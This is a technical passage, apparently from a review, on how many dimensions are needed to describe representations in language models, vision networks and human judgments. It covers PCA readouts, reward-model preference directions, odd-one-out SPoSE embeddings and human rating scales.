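The best number of components also depends on how many examples the readout learns from. Ganesan, Matero and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Pre-trained Transformers for Human-Level NLP*, measured this by predicting people's traits from their writing. They averaged the vectors that the language model RoBERTa produced for each person's messages, which gave 768 numbers per person. The seven tasks covered age and gender, two personality traits, and two measures of mental health. The texts included Facebook posts and essays by 11-year-olds.

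They reduced the vectors to between 16 and 512 principal components. For the Facebook tasks, they fitted PCA to about 56,000 other users, so the directions didn't depend on the size of the training sample. They then drew ten training samples of each size, fitted readouts, and recorded the smallest number of components whose average score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best score. The table gives the median of that number for each group of tasks, by the number of authors in the training sample.

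| Traits predicted | 50 authors | 100 authors | 200 authors | 500 authors | 1,000 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 16 | 128 | 512 | 768 | 768 |
| Personality | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 |
| Mental health | 16 | 22 | 45 | 64 | 64 |

The number for personality rises from 16 to 90 even though the language model and the traits stay the same. With few authors, extra components lead to overfitting. Small samples also make the criterion easier to meet, because their confidence intervals tend to be wider. The smallest number tested was 16, so an entry of 16 means "16 or fewer".

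Predicting age and gender required all 768 dimensions once there were 500 authors. These traits are easier to predict than personality. With 500 authors and 128 components, the correlation was 0.73 for age and 0.35 for extraversion, even after correcting for the unreliability of the personality questionnaire. A stronger signal probably lets the readout use components that contribute only a little.

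Sample size is less of a concern for the wellbeing comparisons, where 14,000 training pairs are plenty for fitting 50 or even 300 weights.

### Which reply people prefer

Developers train reward models to predict which of two replies people will prefer, and use the predictions to train chatbots. A typical reward model ends in a linear readout, so its score is a position along one direction. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for more directions by running PCA on the differences between preferred and rejected replies. Their 550,000 comparisons included judgments by both people and GPT models.

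For a reward model based on Gemma 2B, with 2,048 dimensions, the first component alone scored 73.5% on a general benchmark, compared with 73.3% for a readout trained on the preferences. But the first component did not capture everything people want from a reply. On comparisons about humour, the tenth component scored 96.4% and the trained readout 69.0%. Luo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 100 components for each attribute, which inflates such scores, but probably not by enough to explain the 27-point gap.

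A fairer test used five examples of each attribute to weight 100 components, then scored the combination on other examples. Average accuracy across five attributes rose from 71.4% to 90.0%, and using more than 100 components did not raise it further. However, 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from combining many directions rather than from using the ones found by PCA.

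Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the best direction for predicting preferences should be a leading principal component, but it doesn't work. A reward model is trained to maximise the average of log σ(w·z), where z is the difference between the two vectors, w is the direction and σ is the logistic function. For small values,

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot z)\approx-\ln 2+\frac{w\cdot z}{2}-\frac{(w\cdot z)^2}{8}$$

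Their argument assumes that the differences average to zero, which removes the middle term. The last term is negative, so among directions of equal length, this approximation favours the one with the least variance. The first component more likely succeeds because the reward model's earlier training spread preferred and rejected replies apart along the direction the model uses for scoring.

People's preferences are much harder to read from a model without that training. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same layers four times. A linear readout from all 2,048 dimensions picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs, and one from the top 512 components did so in 62.5%. Kirin did not test fewer components, so the number needed could be well below 512. A small nonlinear network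 reached 64.9% from the same 512 components, so the linear readout had missed some of the information in them.

The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a different evaluator. The test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin averaged over both orders, the evaluator's accuracy was 64.7%. The same mistake is possible in any study of paired differences where the order of the pair reveals the answer.

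Some recent low counts are of coordinates, not directions. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) used representations from Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly English texts favour one order of a word pair, as in "salt and pepper". A readout with nonzero weights on about 12 of the 2,560 coordinates reached a correlation of 0.522. Those weights together define a single direction. The readout predicts a pattern in what people write, not in the model's own choices.

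### Multiple-choice answers

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested 28 open models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2 and Gemma, on exam subjects, sentiment, grammar, and cause and effect. A model answers with the letter of an option, so its choice depends on its output at the last token of the prompt. They shuffled the options so that a preference for one letter would not distort the results.

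At each layer, they collected the last token's vector for every question in a dataset and estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors with TwoNN, GRIDE and a related method. They also applied the model's final output step to each layer's vectors to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. This can miss answers in the early layers, which may encode them in a form that the final step can't decode.

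The intrinsic dimension was mostly between 5 and 37, while the ambient dimension ranged from 768 to 4,096. Estimates for the output each layer's small network adds to the residual stream typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Estimates for the residual stream itself changed more gradually. In many models, accuracy rose sharply soon after the peak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the models compress information just before they reach an answer, but describe the evidence as correlational.

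The pattern was clear for COPA, a test of cause and effect, but flatter for science and mathematics exam questions. On arithmetic problems without answer options, accuracy in the larger models began to rise where the intrinsic dimension was at a low point, not after a peak.

Llama models with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied greatly between datasets. There was no such relationship across all the models that beat the baseline. The intrinsic dimension is therefore a poor predictor of a model's accuracy.

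These estimates count the dimensions the vectors occupy, not those needed to predict the answers. In the last layer, the limit for linear classifiers applies, because the model scores each letter by the inner product of its final normalised vector with a fixed vector for that letter. One direction is therefore enough to predict a choice between two options, and three are enough for a choice among four, however complicated the reasoning that produced the vector. An intrinsic dimension of 20 in that layer would mostly reflect other differences between the questions.

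Earlier layers have no such limit, so the number of dimensions needed there has to be tested. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did this with sequences generated by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would track the probability of each state, and the test measured how well a linear readout could recover those probabilities from a model's top k components. Accuracy levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components. Very few were needed when each observation revealed a lot about the hidden state, and more when observations were less informative. Small numbers of components did worst in the middle layers. However, the readout predicts the ideal observer's probabilities, which may differ from the model's own answers.

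### Which task a model chooses

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the wellbeing study among those that use a model's own preferences. Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a request for advice, and recorded which one the model chose to do. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear readout to predict the utilities from the model's representation of the task.

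On new tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The readout was again limited to a single direction, so these correlations don't show that preferences are one-dimensional. The direction still worked on kinds of task left out of its training, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87, which is more informative. The same readout separated true statements from false ones. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found one dominant direction for judgments of what is good and what is true, so calling such a direction "preference" or "wellbeing" may be too specific.

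Gilg and colleagues then removed the direction from Gemma's vectors, trained a new readout on what was left, and repeated the process. On the kinds of task used in training, the new readouts were almost as accurate as the original. On new kinds, accuracy collapsed after the first removal. Many directions therefore predict the model's choices on the kinds of task used in training, but only the original one also predicts them well on new kinds.

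The number of useful directions also increased when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play other characters, some with very different preferences. The second direction predicted those characters' utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third direction predicted utilities for some characters but failed for those whose instructions reversed the model's usual preferences. Gilg and colleagues conclude that describing how preferences shift between characters takes at least two dimensions.

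A direction that predicted choices well also didn't always influence them. Adding the direction to the vectors for one task and subtracting it from those for the other almost completely controlled Gemma's choices. The same change had little effect in a small test on Qwen, even though the readout was more accurate there. Removing the direction from Gemma as it ran left 98–99% of its choices unchanged.

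## Dimensions inferred from odd-one-out choices

The studies discussed so far started from a network's representation and reduced it. Researchers can't do that with a person, or with a commercial model whose activations they can't see, but they can ask either one to pick the odd one out from a set of items. They then fit a short vector for each item so that the vectors reproduce as many of the choices as possible. These vectors form a choice-based embedding. The dimensions counted are those of the fitted vectors, so there is no ambient dimension to compare the number with.

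### From choices to vectors

*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual method, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). Unlike ratings on named scales, it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which properties matter. Fitting takes five steps.

1. Give every object a vector of random positive weights, with more dimensions than the data are likely to support. Zheng and colleagues used 90.
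2. For each trial, compute the inner products of the three pairs of objects and turn them into choice probabilities, using the formula for odd-one-out trials with T = 1.
3. Adjust the weights to make the observed choices more probable, with a penalty on the size of the weights. No weight may fall below zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 over all the trials until the weights settle.
5. Delete the dimensions whose weights have shrunk to nearly zero for every object.

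The quantity to minimise is

$$L=-\sum_t \ln p_t+\lambda\sum_i\sum_f x_{if}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the embedding assigns to the choice made in trial t, $x_{if}$ is the weight of object i on dimension f, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier trial with the cat, the dog and the car, the invented vectors gave the car a probability of 0.70 and the cat 0.20. That trial would add 0.35 to L if the participant picked the car and 1.60 if the participant picked the cat.

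Because weights can't be negative, two objects don't count as more similar just because they both lack a property. A hammer and a cloud both have 0 on an "animal" dimension, so it adds nothing to their similarity. If negative weights were allowed, both could have −1, and the product of the two would make them more similar.

The rule against negative weights also helps to fix the axes. Jha and colleagues could rotate the output of their bottleneck without changing any prediction, so its individual dimensions had no special status. In SPoSE, most rotations break this rule. For example, a 45-degree rotation moves objects at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which gives the second object a negative weight.

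The penalty reduces the number of dimensions. Suppose every object has the same weight on one dimension as on another, and two of the objects have weights of 1 on both. These dimensions add 2 to the two objects' inner product, and the four weights sum to 4. A single dimension with weights of √2 also adds 2 to the inner product, but its two weights sum to only 2.83, so merging the dimensions lowers the penalty without changing any prediction. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 in both cases, so merging would not lower it. SPoSE therefore tends to combine similar dimensions unless the choices contain enough evidence to separate them. The amount of evidence needed depends on λ, which researchers set by testing predictions on held-out choices.

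### People's choices about 1,854 objects

Zheng and colleagues fitted SPoSE to 1.45 million choices about photographs of 1,854 objects. They started with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained after fitting. Many of these have an obvious meaning, such as being an animal, being made of metal or being red.

On new triplets, the 49-dimensional embedding predicted 63.7% of people's choices, against a noise ceiling of 67.3%. That is about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. A set of 300-dimensional vectors derived from text predicted only 49.3%, because they had not been fitted to this behaviour.

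The dimensions vary somewhat from one fit to the next. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit 11 times on the same choices with different random starting weights, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions each time. On average, about 39 dimensions in one fit correlated at 0.8 or more with a dimension in another, so roughly ten had no close counterpart.

The count rose to 66 dimensions with a larger dataset, Hebart and colleagues' 4.70 million choices about the same objects. But accuracy on new choices was 64.1%, hardly higher than before, and the ceiling was similar to the earlier one, at 67.2%.

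The extra 17 dimensions probably made so little difference because researchers sample triplets at random. With 1.45 million random triplets, each pair of objects appears together two or three times on average, and with 4.70 million about eight times. Even fewer triplets test fine distinctions within a category. If a tenth of the objects are animals, one random triplet in 1,000 consists of three animals, and a dimension that separates birds from fish matters mainly in those trials. The smaller dataset would contain about 1,450 such triplets and the larger one 4,700. More data can therefore reveal finer dimensions, but these dimensions barely affect accuracy on random triplets. Zheng and colleagues suggested collecting more choices to find distinctions within categories.

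So 66 is the number of dimensions that one method could support with 4.70 million choices about these photographs, not a fixed property of the human mind. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) used a different fitting method on the same choices and obtained a similar number, 68. The number changes more when the items are different. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports 50 dimensions from 1.3 million choices about 1,388 nouns, and *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 from 1.8 million choices about 600 photographs of materials.

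### ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision

Du and colleagues used the same triplets for both models as for people, and fitted a separate SPoSE embedding to each model's 4.7 million choices. They gave Gemini the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 could not process images, so they gave it each object's name and a short definition. Both models date from 2022–23, so the results may not hold for current ones.

| Whose choices | Accuracy | Noise ceiling | Share of the ceiling | Share of the possible improvement over guessing |
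|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 86% | 74% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95% | 91% |

Each row shows how well an embedding predicts new choices by the model or group of people it was derived from. Similar accuracies for Gemini and people therefore don't mean that Gemini chooses like a person. Gemini's embedding is also a less complete description of its choices. Gemini's ceiling is higher, so a similar accuracy leaves about a quarter of the possible improvement unexplained, compared with a tenth for people.

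The ceilings are not directly comparable, because the human ceiling measures agreement between people, while each model's ceiling measures the consistency of its own answers, including any consistency due to biases. For instance, a model that tends to favour the middle object will answer consistently across repetitions, but SPoSE cannot predict those answers because its vectors contain no information about position.

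The models' ceilings are also surprisingly low. Du and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.01. A model should give nearly the same answer every time at that setting, but ChatGPT-3.5's ceiling of 65.1% implies that it often changed its answer.

All three embeddings have 66 dimensions because Du and colleagues chose that number for the models to match the existing human embedding. They started with 100 dimensions, ran the fit several times, removed near-duplicates and kept the 66 with the largest total weights. To check whether more dimensions would help, they used the embeddings to predict similarities among 48 typical objects, and accuracy stopped improving at around 60 dimensions for both models and for people. But this test may be too easy to reveal finer dimensions. Zheng and colleagues also tested their embedding on 48 objects, each from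 a different category, and an embedding can predict similarities in such a set without being able to tell one bird from another.

Comparing the dimensions themselves is more informative. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they used a threshold of only 0.2, at which two dimensions could share as little as 4% of their variance.

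Animals, food and technology appear in all three embeddings. Only the human embedding has separate dimensions for red, white and black, while the models' embeddings have narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear. For ChatGPT-3.5, the missing colours may reflect the input more than the model, since a definition of a fire engine need not mention that it is red. Du and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions of each photograph brought the language model's choices closer to people's. A fairer test would compare the language model's choices with those of people who also saw only words, as in the study of 1,388 nouns.

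### How many dimensions each object needs

Most objects have substantial weights on only a few dimensions. An almond, for example, scores highly on food and hardly at all on vehicles or clothing. In the 49-dimensional embedding, the typical object had 14 weights above zero, and the number ranged from 3 to 29.

To find out how many weights matter, Du and colleagues removed each object's smallest weights step by step and measured how well the rest predicted the choices. Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker ran an earlier version of this test in 2020 on a 49-dimensional embedding of 1.46 million human choices. Riesenhuber (2020) gives the result in *How the mind sees the world*.

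| Whose choices | Dimensions in the embedding | Dimensions kept per object for 95–99% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66 | 3–8 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 66 | 2–10 |
| People | 66 | 7–13 |
| People, 2020 study | 49 | 6–11 |

The researchers kept a different set of dimensions for each object, so this table does not show that about ten dimensions are enough to predict people's choices. The invented embedding below shows why.

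| Object | Animal | Food | Vehicle | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Van | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Six objects form 20 triplets. In 12 of them, two objects belong to the same category and the third is the odd one out. In two more, the strawberry and the fire engine go together because both are red, and the cat or the dog is the odd one out. In the other six, no two objects have anything in common, so the embedding's predictions are no better than chance.

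If we keep only one dimension per object, the one with its largest weight, the predictions for the 12 same-category triplets stay the same, and the other two useful predictions, which depend on redness, become guesses. But the weights we kept lie in three different columns. If we instead keep a single column for all the objects, say "animal", we can predict only the four triplets that contain both the cat and the dog.

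With 100 categories instead of three, one weight per object could still be enough, but the embedding would need 100 columns. The number of weights needed per object measures how sparse the vectors are and doesn't limit the number of dimensions in the whole space. It also differs from Jha and colleagues' 10 to 20 dimensions for similarity ratings, because they kept the same directions for every photograph in a set.

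Some of the sparsity comes from the method, because the penalty pushes small weights towards zero. The difference between people and the models probably has another cause, since Du and colleagues used similar penalties for all three, with λ between 0.0035 and 0.004. They suggest that ChatGPT-3.5 needed fewer dimensions because it had no visual input. Its full embedding also predicted fewer choices correctly. If performance in this test means accuracy, keeping 95% of 56.7% requires an accuracy of only 53.9%, which keeps 88% of the embedding's improvement over guessing.

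### No clear cut-off

Researchers disagree about whether the human embedding is low-dimensional. *From fluffy to valuable*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' statement about the 2020 study, quotes Martin Hebart as saying that it takes "surprisingly few dimensions" to characterise the objects around us. The number of dimensions, 49, is small compared with the 1,854 objects, but Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) argue in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects* that people's mental representations have a high-dimensional structure.

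They ran PCA on the 66-dimensional human embedding for 720 of the objects. The variance fell gradually over all the available components, although SPoSE dimensions can be correlated and a few components could therefore have captured nearly all of it. The decline followed a power law, meaning that the variance of the n-th component is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for some constant α, so there is no cutoff between important and unimportant components.

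If α is 1, for example, the second component has half the variance of the first, the third has a third as much as the first, and so on. The first ten of 66 components then hold 61% of the variance, and 52 are needed to reach 95%. The participation ratio, however, is only 14, so the same embedding could count as high-dimensional or low-dimensional depending on the measure.

Gauthaman and Bonner applied PCA to the fitted embedding rather than to the choices, so they could not have found more than 66 dimensions. They expect the power law to continue well beyond 66 if somebody fits the choices without the sparsity penalty and the ban on negative weights, but they have not shown this. They also did not check the smaller components against a second set of choices, so some of these may be noise.

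They have independent evidence that many of the smaller components carry real information. Using brain scans of three people who viewed photographs of the same 720 kinds of object, they counted the dimensions along which the embedding and the brain activity varied together in held-out data. In later visual areas, the count reached the maximum the method could detect. When they compared only the brain scans across people, they found about 1,000 shared dimensions, although those dimensions need not affect anyone's choices.

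If there is no natural cut-off, a researcher needs some other rule for deciding when to stop adding dimensions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, propose choosing the number that best predicts held-out similarities. They first turn the odd-one-out choices into a table of similarities. If people saw two objects together in m triplets and kept them together as the most similar pair in c of those, the estimated similarity is

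$$s=\frac{c+1}{m+2}$$

This gives 7/10 for a pair that appeared eight times and stayed together six times. They then look for non-negative vectors whose inner products reproduce the table.

Ordinary cross-validation can make the number of dimensions too high here, because the entries in the table are not independent. Suppose there is only one dimension, and four objects have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The similarity of the first and fourth objects is 1 × 4 = 4. But anyone who knows three other entries can work it out without having seen it:

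$$s_{14}=\frac{s_{12}\,s_{34}}{s_{23}}=\frac{2\times 12}{6}=4$$

Holding out that entry would not test whether the vectors can predict something new. Mahner, Lam and colleagues therefore hide so much of the table during fitting that the remaining entries no longer determine the hidden ones. In simulations, this method estimated the true number of dimensions more accurately than two common rules based on eigenvalues.

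On real data, including human judgments, brain recordings, network activations and word associations, their method selected from 2 to 268 dimensions. They also warn that if a researcher allows too many dimensions, the extra ones may look meaningful even though they reflect noise. Du and colleagues judged 60 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions easy to label, which is encouraging, but people are good at finding a theme in any handful of photographs, so an easy label doesn't show that a dimension reflects more than noise. Du and colleagues partly guarded against this by also fitting dimensions to random representations, and those dimensions had no recognisable meaning.

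### Similar counts, different contents

Mahner and colleagues compared people with the image classifier VGG-16. The network cannot answer questions, so they calculated its choices from the inner products of its activations near the output. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects.

The fit produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's embedding accounted for 84% of the variance in the similarities between photographs, and the human one for 83%. These similar numbers alone don't show that the network and people organise objects in much the same way.

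The human and network dimensions were quite different in content. Two raters looked at the photographs with the largest weights on each dimension and classed it as visual, semantic or a mixture. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as being food-related. The network's were more often visual, such as being round or stringy, or mixed, such as being both green and organic. Four other image networks showed the same visual bias. A similar number of dimensions is therefore very weak evidence that a network and people represent the same things.

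Because the researchers calculated VGG-16's choices from its activations, they could also compare the embedding with those activations. A linear readout predicted every one of the 70 dimensions with an R² above 0.75, and most with an R² above 0.85, so the dimensions correspond fairly closely to directions in the layer. This doesn't show that the network uses those directions to classify photographs, since the researchers made up the odd-one-out task and the rule for answering it.

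In a much larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for dimensions that many networks share. They described each of 162 vision models by 50 non-negative dimensions. They set that number themselves to make the models comparable, and report that other choices gave similar results. For each of the resulting 8,100 dimensions, they measured how closely it matched a dimension in the other models.

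People could interpret most of the dimensions that recurred in many models. Raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions usually grouped photographs by the kind of object, and models with more of them predicted people's similarity judgments better.

However, the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to that model's similarities as the shared ones did. The correlation between how widely a dimension recurred and how much it contributed was only 0.01. Researchers who kept only the dimensions that make sense to people could therefore lose much of what distinguishes one photograph from another inside a particular model.

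### Choices and hidden states

A language model's odd-one-out choices can differ from those a researcher would calculate from its representations. Du and colleagues tested this with two open models and 48 objects. For each model, they estimated the similarity of every pair of objects in two ways, from its answers to odd-one-out questions and from its representations. The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also processes images.

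Qwen2-VL's answers were also much closer to people's judgments than its activations were, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.49). One likely reason is that Du and colleagues took Qwen2-VL's activations only from the part that processes images. The later layers, which combine the image with the question and produce an answer, could have changed the similarities considerably. Activations from another layer might have matched the answers better.

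Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, examined every layer of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common nouns and two tasks other than the odd-one-out task. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Over 313 trials per cue, each of the other nouns appeared as a candidate once. In the free-association task, the model gave five words in response to the cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

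For each task, they treated two cues as similar if the model tended to give the same responses to both. They then compared these similarities with the similarities between the words' hidden states, averaging over all layers and four ways of presenting the words.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
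| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

The forced choices contain information about the hidden states, but much less than the hidden states of other models do. A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to about 18% of the variance, compared with 55% for a correlation of 0.74. On average, only one of the five words nearest to a given word in the hidden states was also among the five nearest according to the forced choices.

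The forced choices contained some information specific to the model. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities for words they had left out of the fitting. Predictions from the other models and the two sets of word vectors had an average R² of 0.569. Adding the model's forced choices raised this by 0.022, while adding its free associations raised it by only 0.002.

Forced choice probably works better because every cue shares the same pool of possible responses. In free association the model can answer with any word, so two related cues may have few responses in common, which leaves little data for estimating their similarity. The odd-one-out task also limits the possible answers, which may be one reason it has produced stable embeddings.

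The result also depended on how the researchers obtained the hidden states, so there is no single set of hidden-state similarities that the choices ought to match. The correlation with the forced choices was 0.35 when they averaged a word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they took the vector from the instructions for the forced-choice task. The best layers were about 72% of the way through the network with the first method and about 30% with the second.

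We therefore can't infer from a small choice-based embedding how many dimensions a model's hidden states occupy or how many the model uses. Many representations could lead to the same choices, and any direction that never changes an answer will be missing from the embedding. Schiekiera and colleagues describe their results as correlational and recommend following them up by changing the model's hidden states.

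## Comparison with human ratings

In an odd-one-out task, people can compare the items on any property they like. In a rating task, the researcher chooses the properties and people score every item on each one. These scores give each item a vector, and researchers can analyse the vectors with PCA as they would a network's activations. But the number of dimensions they find depends partly on which scales, items and raters the researcher chose, so comparing it with a model's requires care.

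### Building a vector from ratings

Suppose 24 people rate the word "thief" on a scale from kind to cruel. Their average score is one coordinate of the word's vector, and 28 such scales give 28 coordinates. Psychologists have used this method since the 1950s. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) describes the method's best-known result, which is that ratings on dozens of scales reduce to about three dimensions with surprisingly little loss of information. These dimensions are evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

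The number of scales limits how many dimensions human ratings can have. Ratings on 28 scales can't have more than 28 dimensions, even if people distinguish words in hundreds of ways. The number of items also sets a limit, as it did for Jha and colleagues' 120 photographs.

The number of dimensions depends on which scales the researcher includes. Suppose people's scores for pleasantness, size, speed and age are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The participation ratio is 4. If the researcher adds nine scales that people treat as synonyms for pleasantness, the eigenvalues become 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the participation ratio falls to 169/103, or about 1.6, even though the people and items are the same. Kozlowski and colleagues made this kind of choice when they dropped 12 of their original 40 scales, some of them because they were too similar to others.

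Researchers can also keep each rater's answers separate. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) represent each of 57 questionnaire statements as a vector with one entry per respondent. They treat a language model's vector for the same statement in the same way, with one entry per coordinate. The number of entries depends on the size of the survey in one case and the width of the model in the other, but the similarities between statements can still be compared. After subtracting the average vector from every statement's vector, Pellert and colleagues could use the model's vectors to account for 55% of the variance in the similarities between the 19 human values that the questionnaire measures.

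### Averaging across raters

Individual ratings contain error, which raises the measured number of dimensions. Suppose the true scores on three scales have eigenvalues of 90, 9 and 1, and a single rater adds independent error with a variance of 20 to each scale. The eigenvalues become 110, 29 and 21, and the participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.91. Averaging four raters cuts the error variance to 5 and the participation ratio to 1.43. Studies with more raters per item will therefore tend to find fewer dimensions.

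But some of the variation that averaging removes is real disagreement between people. If half of the raters find roller coasters delightful and half find them horrible, the average is neutral, the same as for a filing cabinet. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), which compares how people and language models judge emotional situations, raters often disagreed, but each person disagreed with the others in a consistent way. A rater's typical departures from the consensus in one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with those in the other half.

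These differences can have many dimensions of their own. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) examined ratings of 150 jokes by 11,067 people. The average rating was a poor guide to what any one person would find funny. Learning from 50 of a person's own ratings improved the predictions by 0.056, or by 0.070 with a 16-dimensional model. Going to 32 dimensions added almost nothing. These dimensions describe how people differ, so no analysis of average ratings could find them.

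### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and the model need to judge the same items in the same form. The form differed in the odd-one-out comparison with ChatGPT-3.5, where people saw photographs and the model received definitions.

They also need to do the same task. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, gave 21 language models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In one, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87. In the other, the models freely listed properties of abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded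 0.38, although two groups of people would have a correlation above 0.9 with each other.

On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78.4% of the ceiling for ratings and 31.8% for lists, so the choice of words doesn't explain the gap. A named scale specifies the dimension to use, so good ratings don't show that the model would use that dimension unprompted. When they listed properties freely, the models produced too many word associations and too few properties related to emotions and inner states.

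The readout and the threshold should also be the same for both representations, for the same reasons as when comparing networks. If a researcher fits weights to one representation and uses raw similarities for the other, the first has an advantage that comes from the fitting rather than from its content.

Noise in the model's answers and in the human ratings needs to be handled comparably. A model usually gives one answer per question, while a human score is an average over several people who disagree. Unreliable ratings lower the correlation between people and a model, and they raise the human dimension count. Repeating the analysis with different human data also helps. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared directions in language models with five sets of human ratings. The directions correlated moderately with how pleasant an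 emotion is and weakly with how intense it is in all five sets.

### Words on antonym scales

Kozlowski and colleagues compared survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with the positions of the same words in language models. They took these positions from the models' embedding matrices, which hold the one vector each token has before any layer processes it. These vectors don't depend on context, unlike the activations in most of the studies described so far.

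To find the direction for a scale such as good–bad, they took ten pairs of antonyms with similar meanings, including good and bad, and great and awful. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them:

$$d=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+-a_j^-\rVert}$$

A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. This method uses no human ratings, so the ratings can serve as an independent test. For three sizes of the open model Gemma 3, the correlation between the scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

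The correlations between scales in Gemma 3 12B also closely matched those in the survey (0.82 across all pairs of scales). For example, if people tend to rate soft things as kind, soft words tended to score as kind in the model too.

In a PCA of the 28 scores, the first three components explained between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the scales had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 11%. With 301 words, chance correlations between the scales would raise that figure somewhat, but not to 40%.

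That result is much weaker than the claim that a language model represents meaning in three dimensions. The three components leave out about half of the variance in the scores, so they would fall far short of a 95% threshold. The model's vectors also have more than a thousand dimensions, and projecting them onto 28 directions had discarded most of each vector before PCA began, including any differences between words that lay outside those directions.

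The three components only partly matched between people and Gemma. The first was evaluation for both, and the third was roughly activity, with words such as "tornado" at one end for people and "rapid" for Gemma. The second component separated "lazy" and "soft" from "sword" and "army" in people's ratings, which suggests power, whereas in Gemma it separated "plain" and "base" from "spicy" and "fiery", a contrast Kozlowski and colleagues call vibrancy.

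They also tested whether the overlap between scales affects the model's output. They moved a word's vector along one scale, for example to make "winter" more beautiful, and asked the model to choose between antonyms from another scale. The model became more likely to call winter kind. This side effect was larger when the two directions were more closely aligned, reaching an average of about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. So these directions affect the model's answers when somebody asks it for a rating.

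### Judgments of emotional situations

The human and model counts were closest in *Too Categorical to be Human*. The researchers wrote 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions and asked people 17 questions about each, such as how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it required and who was responsible. After they removed low-quality responses, 41 people remained, with an average of 3.7 human ratings for each question about each scenario. Eight language models answered the same questions, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

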